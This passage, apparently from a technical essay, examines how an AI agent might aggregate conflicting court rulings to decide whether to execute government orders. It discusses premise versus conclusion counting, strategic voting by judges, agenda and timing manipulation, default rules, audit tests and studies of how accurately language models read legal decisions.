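A settled two-part test offers another way out. Mongin's rule, under which the agent answers "yes" only when all the courts do, is independent and monotonic, and with the test fixed it always gives complete and consistent answers. No court can gain by misstating its findings under that rule, but the cost is the one noted earlier, that any single court can veto the order. (As with the earlier theorem, a richer logic of conditionals also removes the impossibility.)

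Whether an authority uses an opportunity to steer the result depends on its motives. Dietrich and List call an authority *outcome-oriented* if it cares only about whether the collective verdict matches its own, and *reason-oriented* if it cares only about whether the collective answers on the premises match its own. Premise counting gives reason-oriented authorities no incentive to lie. Court 3 would not deny notice if it wanted the agent to answer that question correctly, because the lie would make the agent's correct answer wrong.

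Counting premises and counting conclusions lead to the same verdict when authorities are outcome-oriented and each follows its best strategy. Under a conjunctive test, every court that holds the order lawful accepts all the conditions, and every court that holds it unlawful votes to reject them all. Each condition then gets as many votes as "lawful" would get in a count of conclusions. Premise counting therefore also loses its advantage in accuracy. In the earlier model with eleven authorities, its chance of recognizing a lawful order would drop from 85 percent to 47 percent.

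Dietrich and List direct this result at supporters of deliberative democracy such as Pettit, who prefer premise counting and expect deliberation to make people care about reasons. They treat the motive that a given setting produces as an empirical question. An authority with either motive wants the group to agree with at least part of what it believes, but not every authority wants this. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but does not want the group to say so, because a tax would follow. Similarly, an executive office that privately doubts that an order is lawful but wants it carried out can vote "lawful", and counting conclusions does not protect against that.

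### What judges have to gain

Appeals courts in the United States give their judges little chance to use Court 3's trick. A Supreme Court justice usually votes on the case as a whole, so misstating her view of an issue does not usually change who wins (Caminker 2000, *Strategic Voting on Multimember Courts*). But an agent that extracts findings from opinions and counts them issue by issue gives judges that chance.

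Authorities have little incentive to steer the result for now. A judge who wants to stop a freeze in her own case can do so with her verdict, and she has no reason to think about an agent that may later combine her findings with those of other courts. That could change if such agents became common and lawyers began explaining to judges how the agents count findings.

A false finding would also cause problems for a court. The judge has to defend it in writing, the losing side can appeal, and if an appeals court finds that a form of notice was inadequate, that ruling will affect later orders that the judge may want to uphold. Dietrich and List mention such effects on later cases as one reason an authority might be reason-oriented. Caminker likewise lists how often the same issue will recur among the things a justice should weigh before voting against her own view.

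But a court can get much of the benefit by saying nothing. Court 3 has found that no statute allows the freeze, so it has no duty to discuss notice. If it stays silent, only one of the three courts accepts notice, that condition remains open, and the agent cannot conclude from the premises that the order is lawful. Nobody could accuse Court 3 of misstating anything, and an agent cannot tell a tactical omission from ordinary brevity.

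The coding rules proposed earlier offer some protection against false findings, because they count a finding only when the result depends on it. Court 3's result rests on the statute, so the rules would record a false statement about notice as undecided. The drawback is serious, however, because they would also record Court 3's honest finding on notice and Court 2's honest finding on the statute as undecided, and both conditions would stay open.

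### Votes that shape the rule

Judges may also misstate their view of the result, so conclusion counting may not be safe from manipulation. In Dietrich and List's model, conclusion counting produces only a verdict, but real appeals courts also produce a legal rule. A judge might vote for the side they think should lose in order to influence that rule.

*Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts* (Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, 2021) models how judges could steer the result. Cases lie along a line, and each judge has her own view of where the legal rule should divide it. The judges first vote on who wins. Only the judges in the majority then bargain over the rule, which must fit the result and have the support of a majority of the whole court.

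Suppose three judges on one panel disagree about how many days' notice a freeze requires. They prefer 5, 10 and 14 days, and the government gave 12. If they all vote honestly, they uphold the notice 2 to 1, and the two judges in the majority settle on a rule between 5 and 10 days. If the judge who prefers 14 days also votes to uphold, she can join the bargaining and press for 12 days, the strictest rule that fits the result. The group loses either way, but the ruling is now unanimous even though one judge thinks the notice was inadequate.

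An earlier version of the theory, Cameron and Kornhauser's *Bargaining on Appellate Courts* (2013), found that strategic votes do not change who wins when the case falls between the judges' preferred rules, as it does here. They may change the winner when the case lies somewhat outside that range and the judge writing the opinion faces little pressure to compromise. When judges vote strategically in the model, most rulings are unanimous, as they are in the federal appeals courts. Ordinary agreement would also produce unanimous rulings, so this match is weak evidence for the model. It is still a reason for an agent to treat the difference between a 3 to 0 ruling and a 2 to 1 ruling as smaller than the vote counts suggest.

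Parameswaran and colleagues cite Justice Kennedy's vote in *Fulminante* as a rare case of a judge admitting to voting this way. On their account, he voted for a new trial, against his own view of the case, so that he could influence the rule on whether using a coerced confession can be harmless error. This account does not fit the details of the case well. The majority that allowed harmless error consisted of Kennedy and four justices who opposed a new trial, so he did not need to be on the winning side for his vote on that rule to count. His stated reason, that the Arizona court needed a clear instruction, better explains his vote for a new trial.

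Caminker describes votes of that kind as attempts to improve a decision's form instead of its content, and thinks judges generally accept them. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), Justice Powell wrote to Chief Justice Burger that the Court might have no majority opinion if every justice held to a first preference, and he gave up his own. Caminker's main example of a vote aimed at content is Justice Brennan's in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a sex discrimination case. Brennan had earlier argued for the strictest standard of review but failed to win a majority. In *Craig*, he drafted an opinion adopting an intermediate standard, perhaps because he feared that a more conservative Court would later choose the weakest one.

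An agent would be wrong to take either justice's signature as a statement of his own view. It could still rely on the signatures to learn what the Court held, because they determine the holding. But it might mispredict later votes, since a justice who compromised to prevent something worse may vote differently once that danger has passed. Caminker also thinks that justices often trade votes tacitly, with one quickly joining a colleague's opinion in a minor case and hoping for the same courtesy in a more important one. He considers explicit trades rare or nonexistent. He concedes that outsiders can seldom detect strategic votes, so his estimates of how common they are rest largely on anecdotes and his own impressions.

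*Politics from the Bench?* (Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch, 2022) statistically compares Supreme Court votes that decided a case with votes that did not. A justice's ideology predicted her vote better when that vote was decisive. Close cases tend to be politically divisive, so the paper controls for whether a bare majority decided the case, and the difference remained. It appeared mainly when the vote determined whether the Court would set a precedent. When a justice could affect only who won, her ideology predicted her vote no better than usual.

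This suggests that the justices are partly reason-oriented, because they care about the rules they leave behind, but that they sometimes vote against the side they think should win in order to get those rules. Clark and colleagues also found that a justice whose vote was needed for a precedent was less likely to accept the result but reject the majority's reasoning. So when a bare majority signs an opinion and nobody writes separately, the agent has weaker evidence than usual that every signer accepts the reasons. These findings concern nine unusually powerful judges and may not apply to trial courts, which cannot set binding precedent.

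Executive offices face fewer of these constraints. An office can keep its opinion secret and withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient, and no higher court routinely reviews it. The office's lawyers may also work for the people who want the order carried out. A designer can reduce the danger by counting an office's finding only when the agent can check its basis, such as mailing records. That safeguard removes much of the office's influence on questions of pure law, some of which never reach a court.

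### Computational hardness

Some computer scientists have explored whether the difficulty of working out a successful lie could protect against manipulation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) assumes that an authority wants the collective answers to differ from its own on as few questions as possible. It proves that deciding whether any false report would help the authority under the premise-based rule is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed false report, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a useful one in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

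The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a case for a panel of three authorities. The problem is to decide whether any combination of values for m yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. The panel's premises are the m variables and two extra propositions, q1 and q2. Its conclusions are m + 2 differently worded copies of the statement "either q1 is true, or the formula and q2 are both true".

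Authorities 1 and 2 disagree on q2 and on every variable, so Authority 3 has the deciding vote on these. Authorities 1 and 2 both reject q1, which Authority 3 accepts. If Authority 3 reports honestly, the panel rejects q1 and all the copies, so its answers differ from Authority 3's on m + 3 questions. Authority 3 can do better only by getting the copies accepted. To do that, it has to accept q2, which it really rejects, and report values for the variables that make the formula true. The panel's answers then differ from Authority 3's real views on at most m + 2 questions. A useful lie therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

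The theorem gives an agent with three court rulings almost no protection. NP-completeness describes how the work grows in the worst case, and Endriss and colleagues warn against relying on such results in practice. Court 3 has only four possible reports on the statute and the notice. Even with 20 conditions there are about a million, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. The proof also depends on a complicated formula, while most legal tests are short. Under a purely conjunctive test, a court that wants to stop the order can reject every condition without searching.

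Computational hardness can also make a rule difficult to use when every authority answers honestly. Endriss and colleagues show that finding the result of the distance-based rule, which picks the nearest consistent set of answers, is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A designer who chose a rule for its hardness would make the agent's decisions hard for everyone else to check.

Outsiders may also try to change the result. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan 2016) studies this for the distance-based rule, also known as the Kemeny procedure. In *bribery*, someone changes the reports of up to k judges, and in *control*, someone adds questions to the agenda or deletes them. As with false reports, the hope is that a successful plan takes too much computation to find.

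For a small panel, the number of courts that an outsider has to influence matters much more than the computation. In the freeze order case, influencing one court is enough, whichever count the agent uses. In the earlier example with five courts and three conditions, each condition passed by 4 to 1 and the order failed by 3 to 2. If the agent counts conclusions, someone who wants that order carried out needs one court to change its verdict. If the agent counts premises, someone who wants to stop it needs two courts to change their finding on the same condition. When an order must meet every condition to be lawful, an opponent can target the condition with the least support, while a supporter has to win a majority on every condition that fails.

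A higher threshold makes it harder to secure approval by influencing courts, but easier to secure a refusal. Suppose nine courts rule and the agent needs seven votes for each condition. If all nine would otherwise find an order lawful, someone who wants to block it has to influence three of them, compared with five under simple majority.

### Splitting a premise

Whoever writes the list of questions can change the premise-based verdict without influencing any court. Suppose all three courts agree that a statute allows the freeze but disagree only about the notice. To be valid, the notice had to arrive before the freeze and name the accounts.

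| | Did the notice arrive in time? | Did it name the accounts? | Was the notice valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Court 2 | yes | no | no |
| Court 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

If the agenda treats valid notice as one premise, that premise fails by 2 to 1 and the agent refuses the order. If the agenda lists the two parts of valid notice separately, each passes by 2 to 1 and the agent carries out the order, even though no court has changed its view. Counting the courts' conclusions gives "unlawful" under either agenda.

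Splitting a premise into parts that must all hold can make an order pass but cannot make it fail, because a majority that accepts the notice as a whole also accepts both of its parts. If valid notice had three required parts and each of three courts rejected a different one, every part would pass even though all three courts found the notice invalid. Someone who wants a refusal would do better to merge premises. The reverse is true when one part is enough, for example when the government may give notice either by mail or in a newspaper.

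Conclusion counting is the extreme case of merging, in which the whole test becomes a single question. Choosing between the two counts is therefore partly a choice about how finely to divide the law, which the law itself rarely specifies. The division can change the verdict even when nobody intends harm. If an agent uses a language model to extract the issues from the rulings, the model may list two issues on one run and three on the next, and the verdict may change as a result.

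Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, asks which rules prevent an agenda setter from exploiting such choices. The two central requirements are independence and respect for every consensus among the authorities, including an implicit one on a question that is not on the agenda. The premise count breaks the second requirement in the three-part example, because all the courts imply that the notice was invalid but the agent finds that it was valid. Dietrich proves that for almost all agendas, only a dictatorship meets both requirements.

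The practical safeguard is to fix the list of premises before any court rules, preferably using the statute's own wording or a higher court's statement of the test. But if Court 1 later holds that a freeze also requires an emergency, the list will not include that requirement, and someone will have to decide whether to add it when they can already see how it would affect the result.

A designer might instead have the agent count at several levels of detail and act only if the order passes at every level. For a conjunctive test, this gives the same result as conclusion counting, because an order that passes as a single question also passes however finely that question is divided. A designer who wants complete protection against splitting must therefore give up every advantage of premise counting.

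### Choosing the panel and the moment

Control over the list of authorities is more powerful, because it can change either count. Adding two offices that support the freeze order would turn its 2 to 1 defeat under the conclusion count into a 3 to 2 win. Opponents can defeat the order under the premise count by adding two authorities that reject the notice, so the notice fails 3 to 2. Litigants can also add authorities by filing new challenges in courts where they expect to win.

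The designer can guard against steering by setting the roster of authorities with a legal criterion, such as every appeals court with jurisdiction over the order, or by drawing it at random from a fixed pool. A roster set by a criterion excludes some relevant rulings, and a small random one can be unrepresentative. Either way, the agent must stop using the roster when a controlling court rules.

Judges can influence whether a higher court resolves a conflict between lower courts. The US Supreme Court takes a case if four of its nine justices want to hear it, but needs five to decide it. *A Rule of Four Five or Three*, an article in the Albany Law Review, reports that justices and clerks speak openly of *defensive denials*, in which a justice votes against hearing a case because she expects to dislike the result. Four justices who expect to lose can't keep a case out by themselves, because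 the other five have enough votes to take it, so at least two of those five must also decline. The conflict then continues, and an agent that sees only the conflict may not realize that some justices preferred to leave it unresolved.

Controlling when members vote can be as useful as controlling who the members are. When US Supreme Court justices meet to discuss a case, they speak in order of seniority, and the most senior justice in the majority chooses who writes the opinion. *Passing and Strategic Voting on the US Supreme Court* used Justice Powell's notes of these meetings to study justices who passed when their turn came. It found that the chief justice and the senior associate justice, who stand to gain the power to assign the opinion, passed for strategic reasons, while the other justices apparently did not. A designer who runs a panel of AI models can remove the advantage of voting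 later by collecting all the answers before revealing any, but then the models cannot correct one another until the answers are revealed. The agent cannot do this with courts, because they publish their rulings at different times.

The official who gives the order may have the greatest advantage if he can choose when the agent counts the rulings. Suppose five courts will rule one after another, and each has a 40 percent chance of holding the freeze lawful, independently of the rest. If the agent waits for all five rulings and follows the majority, the order passes with probability 0.32. If instead the official can ask for a count after every ruling, and the agent acts as soon as "lawful" is ahead, the order can pass earlier. It passes after one ruling if the first court approves (probability 0.4), after three if the first court refuses and the next two approve (0.096), or after five if "lawful"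 takes the lead only then (0.046). The total is 0.54, and the official gains this advantage without influencing any judge.

A designer can keep authorities from steering the result through the timing of the count by setting its date in advance, or by requiring the agent to reverse its action when the majority changes. Both remedies have drawbacks. If the order is to freeze a group's money, for example, waiting gives the group time to move it, and reversing the freeze doesn't undo the harm if the group has already missed its payroll. The sequence in which the agent settles its questions should also be set in advance, because it can determine the verdict under a sequential rule.

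An official might also choose the counting rule after reading the rulings. Under a purely conjunctive test, one who wants the order upheld can pick premise counting every time, because it is never stricter than conclusion counting. Choosing late helps him more when the test mixes "and" and "or", because neither rule is then always the more permissive.

Fixing the rule in advance removes that freedom, and publishing it lets outsiders check that nobody has changed it. But once the rule is public, every authority can see which false finding would produce the result it wants. That risk is worth taking with courts, because they have to defend their findings in public and their verdicts already control their own cases. An executive office or a panel of AI models may have less to lose from a false finding. For them, the designer can deposit the rule with an outside auditor before the authorities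 answer and publish it afterwards. This secrecy protects only the first few orders, because anyone who compares the published answers with the agent's decisions can soon work out how the agent combines the answers.

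## Setting up and testing the agent's procedure

A designer who fixes the agent's rule in advance has four main options. The agent can act on the conclusion count or on the premise count. It can also act on the conclusion count but carry the premise majorities forward to later orders. Or it can count nothing and follow one authority that the designer has named.

### Four designs

An agent that acts on the conclusion count never carries out an order that most of the courts hold unlawful. It also has the least to read, since a court usually announces its verdict in a sentence or two. But when courts reject an order for different reasons, the agent cannot tell the government which condition to fix, and its decisions on related orders can look inconsistent.

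Counting premises solves both problems, but the agent will sometimes carry out an order that most or even all of the courts hold unlawful. The result also depends on how the designer divided the legal test and on whether the agent read every finding correctly.

The idea of carrying premise majorities forward comes from Rich and Knowlton's account of how courts keep both counts. The agent would refuse the freeze order because the courts' verdicts are 2 to 1 against it, but would record the majority view that the statute allows such freezes. This record affects a later order only if the courts disagree about more than one of that order's conditions. If they disagree only about the statute, each court's verdict matches its view of the statute, so counting verdicts gives the same result.

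Suppose a later order requires both the same statute and an emergency, and Courts 1 and 3 find an emergency but Court 2 does not. Only Court 1 accepts both conditions, so the courts reject the order by 2 to 1. An agent that treats the statute as settled counts only the votes on the emergency and carries the order out. It is in effect counting premises, with some of the majorities taken from earlier orders, and its results depend on which order came first. A designer can avoid this by using the stored majorities only to explain decisions and predict appeals, but the agent then differs from one that counts conclusions only in keeping better records.

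An agent that follows one named authority has no conflicting majorities to reconcile, and outsiders can easily check its decisions. This works well when the named authority is the court that would hear a challenge to the order. Otherwise the agent loses the information in the other authorities' rulings. In the earlier accuracy model, a premise count of three courts recognizes more lawful orders than a single court and wrongly approves fewer orders that fail on one condition. Whoever names the authority also gains a lot of power, and the designer needs to name a second authority in case the first has not ruled.

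### A procedure that uses both counts

The two counts agree on most profiles, so the designer often doesn't have to choose between them. In the following proposed procedure, the agent acts when the counts agree and applies a fixed default when they don't. Nobody has yet tested the procedure on real orders.

1. Identify the agent's principal and look for a controlling ruling. If one settles the whole order, follow it and stop. If it settles one condition, take that condition out of the count and work out each court's verdict again.
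2. Fix the list of conditions, the connection rule, the roster of authorities and the date of the count before reading the other rulings.
3. For each court and each condition, record "accepted", "rejected" or "undecided", along with the passage that supports the entry. Record the verdict separately.
4. Check that each court's findings and verdict fit the connection rule, and send any mismatch to a person.
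5. Run both counts. An answer is settled only if more than half of all the courts on the roster give it.
6. If both counts give "lawful", carry out the order. If both give "unlawful", refuse it. Otherwise apply the default.
7. Save the records, explain the decision, and repeat the procedure if a controlling court rules.

The agent looks for a controlling ruling first, partly because a higher court may have stated the legal test, which supplies the list of conditions. The agent also has to check whether that ruling still stands. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formally defines two ways a case can lose its binding force. A case is overruled when a court with the power to overrule it decides a later, relevant case differently. A case is *per incuriam* when the court that decided it departed from a binding precedent without the authority to do so. But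 a case that departs from a precedent is not per incuriam if another court had already overruled that precedent, so the agent has to track the dates of the rulings as well as the ranks of the courts.

The conditions, the courts' answers and the connection rule should be separate records, each with its own version history. *SemTree* (2026), a system that applies written rules to cases, stores its questions, a model's answers and the tree that combines them this way. It also produces a trace for each case, showing the questions, answers and branches it followed. With similar records, an auditor could tell whether an agent's verdict changed because of a new question, a new reading or a new rule.

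However, a designer should not copy the way SemTree produces its questions and its tree. In some of its experiments, a language model read the cases the current tree had got wrong and proposed eight new questions per round. The system then fitted the tree to the answers a particular model gave. That may be a good way to improve accuracy on cases with known answers, but an agent that did the same would be rewriting the legal test after seeing the results.

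Courts that strike down an order often stop at the first condition that fails. Suppose each of three courts either accepts both conditions or rejects one and says nothing about the other. In 21 of the 27 possible profiles, the premise count is settled and agrees with the majority verdict. In the other six, one court upholds the order and the other two reject it on different grounds, so neither condition has a majority either way. The agent never sees a doctrinal paradox in such rulings, but the gaps left by missing answers in these six profiles might hide one. The agent should log gaps separately from disagreements, because a person with access to the mailing records may be able to fill in a missing answer about notice.

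### Choosing the default

The default applies whenever the counts disagree or leave a gap. It should depend on whether anyone can undo the action, which mistake would be worse, and whether a person can answer in time. The designer can settle all three for each type of order before any court rules.

| Order | What a mistake would do | Possible default |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a group's accounts | A wrongful freeze may make the group miss its payroll, and a wrongful refusal may let the money leave the country | Leave the accounts open and ask a lawyer the same day |
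| Destroy seized records | Nobody can restore them | Refuse until a controlling court rules |
| Pay a disputed benefit | The government can try to recover an overpayment, but a family may go hungry without the money | Pay, then ask for a review |
| Close a road before a flood | Drivers lose an hour if the agent closes it wrongly and may drown if it stays open | Close the road, then ask |

Asking a person has drawbacks too. O'Keefe and colleagues think that an agent should probably consult lawyers in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient. The agent can calculate when asking is worth the wait. Suppose it puts the probability that the freeze is lawful at 0.49, and a wrongful freeze is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the harm of a wrongful refusal is 1, the expected harm is 0.49 for refusing and 0.51 × 3 = 1.53 for freezing.

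A lawyer who is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the order is lawful, would reduce the expected loss to 0.2 × (0.49 + 1.53) = 0.40. Asking the lawyer therefore reduces the loss by only about 0.09, and isn't worthwhile if the delay adds more than that. If the lawyer is right 95 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.10, a reduction of 0.39. A human reviewer who is only fairly reliable helps little when refusing already has a lower expected loss than obeying.

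Lawfare's workshop proceedings mention *algorithmic resignation*, in which an organization limits the use of an algorithm and leaves decisions to people, for example when the algorithm is too uncertain. They also warn that an agent might learn to use a stand-in for a protected characteristic in deciding whether to refuse. It might refuse a man's request when it would accept the same request from a woman. A written default for each type of order reduces this risk if the default does not depend on the personal traits of the official or the people affected.

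No default is neutral, and courts and legislatures have the same problem. If the Supreme Court of Canada splits evenly, the lower court's ruling stands, as Rich and Knowlton explain. If a legislature has no majority for change, the law stays as it is. Both defaults favor whoever benefits from the existing position, but they are in place before anyone knows who that will be.

An agent that always kept the existing position would be easy to exploit. A government could impose a short hold on the accounts by other means and then order the agent to maintain it. The default should therefore be based on the burden on the account holder. For example, the agent might neither impose nor continue a freeze unless both counts support it. This default openly favors account holders over the government, and a legislature has a better claim to make that choice than a software company.

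### The procedure on three orders

The table applies the procedure to three cases that have no controlling ruling: the freeze order, the freeze for which either of two statutes is enough, and the freeze with a two-part notice requirement.

| | Freeze order | Either statute is enough | Notice in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the conditions | Statute: yes, 2 to 1. Notice: yes, 2 to 1 | Banking statute: no, 2 to 1. Emergency statute: no, 2 to 1 | Statute: yes, 3 to 0. Arrived in time: yes, 2 to 1. Named the accounts: yes, 2 to 1 |
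| Premise count | lawful | unlawful | lawful |
| Conclusion count | unlawful, 2 to 1 | lawful, 2 to 1 | unlawful, 2 to 1 |
| Procedure with refusal as the default | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Procedure with obedience as the default | freeze | freeze | freeze |
| Follow Court 1 | freeze | freeze | freeze |
| Follow Court 2 | refuse | freeze | refuse |
| Follow Court 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

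The default determines the outcome for all three orders. With refusal as the default, the agent refuses the order that is based on two statutes, even though most of the courts uphold it. A designer who finds this unacceptable can use the conclusion count as the default when the two counts disagree. The procedure then gives the same result as conclusion counting whenever both counts are settled.

In the third case, both counts give "unlawful" if valid notice is treated as a single condition. An agent that refuses by default therefore refuses the order under either list of conditions, while one that obeys by default refuses it under this list and carries it out under the other.

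### Tests for an auditor

An auditor can test the procedure without knowing whether an order is lawful. The counting rules are simple enough to apply by hand, so the auditor can change the input, calculate the correct result and compare it with what the agent does. The Lawfare proceedings list robustness to small changes in the input among the qualities that evaluators can test in legal AI systems.

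| Test | Correct result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Change one court's answer on one condition | A count changes only if a majority changes | The verdict changes although every majority is the same, or an extra "yes" counts against the order |
| Merge or split a condition | The conclusion count stays the same, and so does the action | The same rulings lead to a freeze under one list and a refusal under another |
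| Drop one court | The agent recounts the rest and reports any tie | The result always follows one court, or dropping a controlling ruling changes nothing |
| Submit one ruling twice | Nothing changes | The agent counts four courts instead of three |
| Run the same input again | Nothing changes | The agent records different findings |

The freeze order table has six answers on the conditions. Changing any one of them, along with that court's verdict where necessary, makes the two counts agree. The order becomes lawful on both counts if Court 2 accepts the notice or Court 3 accepts the statute. The other four changes make it unlawful on both. An agent that refuses by default should therefore change its action in two of the six tests and its explanation in all six. An auditor who checks only the action would miss an agent that refuses for the wrong reason.

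When the auditor merges or splits a condition, the recorded answers should also be consistent with each other. If the agent records that Court 2 found the notice valid and also found that it failed to name the accounts, the model has misread something. If the answers are consistent but the agent's action still changes, the fault is in the list of conditions or the default.

Dropping Court 1 from the freeze order case leaves the other two courts split 1 to 1 on each condition, though both rule against the order. Dropping either of the other courts instead leaves the verdict tied. If an agent never reports a tie, it is breaking ties in some way it hasn't disclosed.

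If the agent counts Court 1's ruling twice, the 2 to 1 majority against the order becomes a 2 to 2 tie. The auditor can make this test harder by submitting the second copy in a different format, or by adding an appeals court's decision that affirms the first ruling. When an appeals court has affirmed the ruling, as in the tariff litigation, the agent should count only the higher court's decision.

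The auditor needs difficult questions for the repeat test. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) takes 500 questions from federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented, so each question has a well-written opinion on both sides. The set leaves out decisions longer than 50,000 characters, so it is less useful for testing how an agent reads very long opinions.

### How accurately models read rulings

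*Automated Mapping of Legal Criteria to the Texts of Adjudicatory Decisions* (Westermann, Walker and Savelka, 2026) describes the closest test of the reading step. Models read 50 decisions on disability appeals by US military veterans and reported whether the decision maker had found each legal criterion satisfied. The best model had an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. This score falls when a model reports something wrong or misses something. The result is strong, but it comes from a small sample in one area of law.

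Small error rates add up across a table. If a model reads each entry correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a table with three courts and two conditions has a 17 percent chance of containing at least one error. With nine courts and three conditions, the chance is 56 percent.

Checking each row against the connection rule catches many of these errors. Suppose the agent reads the three verdicts in the freeze order case correctly but misreads one finding. If it records that Court 2 accepted the notice, the row contradicts the court's verdict, and the agent can send the row to a person. The check catches four of the six possible mistakes. It misses a "no" wrongly recorded for Court 2 on the statute or for Court 3 on the notice, because a court that rejects both conditions would also hold the order unlawful.

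Either of the missed errors makes both counts give "unlawful", so undetected misreadings make the agent more likely to refuse. Under a disjunctive test, they make it more likely to obey. For courts with several judges, the agent has to check each judge separately. A mismatch between a judge's vote and findings is not always an error, since Justice Kennedy's vote in *Fulminante* did go against his own findings.

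A model can also miss a finding altogether. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive general-purpose model, to extract the legal issues from Italian tax judgments and record how the court had decided each one. Two experts in tax law checked 50 judgments. Only 4 of the 78 issues the model reported were absent from the judgments, but it found only 70 percent of the issues listed by one expert and 82 percent of those listed by the other, partly because the instructions asked for the main issues, "typically one or two". An agent with this problem would record "undecided" where a court had ruled.

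On the 20 judgments that both experts read, one found 47 issues and the other found only 37 of those, even though they had written the guidelines together. If two experts divide the same judgments this differently, an agent that takes its conditions from the rulings will have an unstable agenda. Piccioli and colleagues' model also gave different results on identical inputs, even with settings meant to prevent this. Giving the model a fixed list of conditions, as Westermann and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem.

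The experts gave the model's summaries of outcomes an average of 4.89 out of 5, the highest score for any part of its output. Its explanations of why the court had cited a source were faithful only 81 percent of the time. This favors conclusion counting when nobody can check the agent's reading, because the count depends on outcomes, the part the model reads best.

Piccioli and colleagues also found a simple way to catch invented sources. They compared every citation in the model's output with the text of the judgment and removed those they could not find. This reduced the share of invented citations from 11.7 to 0.9 percent but also removed 7 of the 233 real ones. An agent can check the passages that support its entries in the same way. This will catch an invented quotation but not a real one that the model has misunderstood.

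Models have had more trouble recognizing that a precedent is no longer good law. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. Given the full text of the later decision, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly named every overruled case 73 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored 71 percent overall, but 82 percent on decisions since 1954 and 35 percent on those before 1882.

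The models also answered a simpler question, whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes.

| | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 3 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 131 | 5 |

GPT-5 has the better score, but Gemini's errors would be safer in this procedure, because an "unknown" sends the question to a person, while a wrong denial leads the agent to follow a precedent that no longer binds anyone. Both models date from mid-2025, and newer ones will probably do better. For express overrulings by the Supreme Court, the agent does not need a model, because it can check the published list from which Zhang and colleagues took their cases.

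Other results vary with the task. In *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (2025), a model trained to label parts of Taiwanese criminal judgments, including their holdings, found over 90 percent of the relevant passages, and about 80 percent of its labels were correct. In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), 91.75 percent of the descriptions of criminal conduct that a model extracted from court decisions matched those chosen by human readers. The decisions' consistent structure and special letter spacing made the task easier. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested models on identifying the holding of a case, and the best, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of only 0.744. GPT-4o is now old, so its score is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current systems.

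Some high scores may also overstate how well a model reads. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports that some court decisions contain the names of the labels that models must assign, and that this accounts for part of most models' scores on those tasks. If a ruling ends with "the order is unlawful", a model might likewise guess from that line that the court rejected a condition. An auditor can hide the verdict and check whether the model still gives the same answers on the statute and the notice.

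The auditor should also test whether the agent can recognize when a court has not ruled on an issue. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has models pick the holding for which a court cited a case from five candidates, and one version also lets them answer that none fits. For the freeze order, the auditor could delete Court 3's discussion of notice and check that the agent changes the entry to "undecided". *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) scores whether a response mentions an issue separately from whether it reaches the right conclusion on it. An auditor needs both scores because the agent could miss a finding, which leaves a gap, or get it wrong, which can reverse a majority.

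The agent should work from the text of the rulings. In Manrique and colleagues' test of Colombian law, the models answered from memory, and only about half of the legal sources they cited in free-text answers were correct. Even when the agent has the text, a person should check the entries that could change the agent's action. For an agent that refuses the freeze order by default, those entries are Court 2's finding on notice and Court 3's finding on the statute, so a lawyer can check two passages instead of reading three full opinions.
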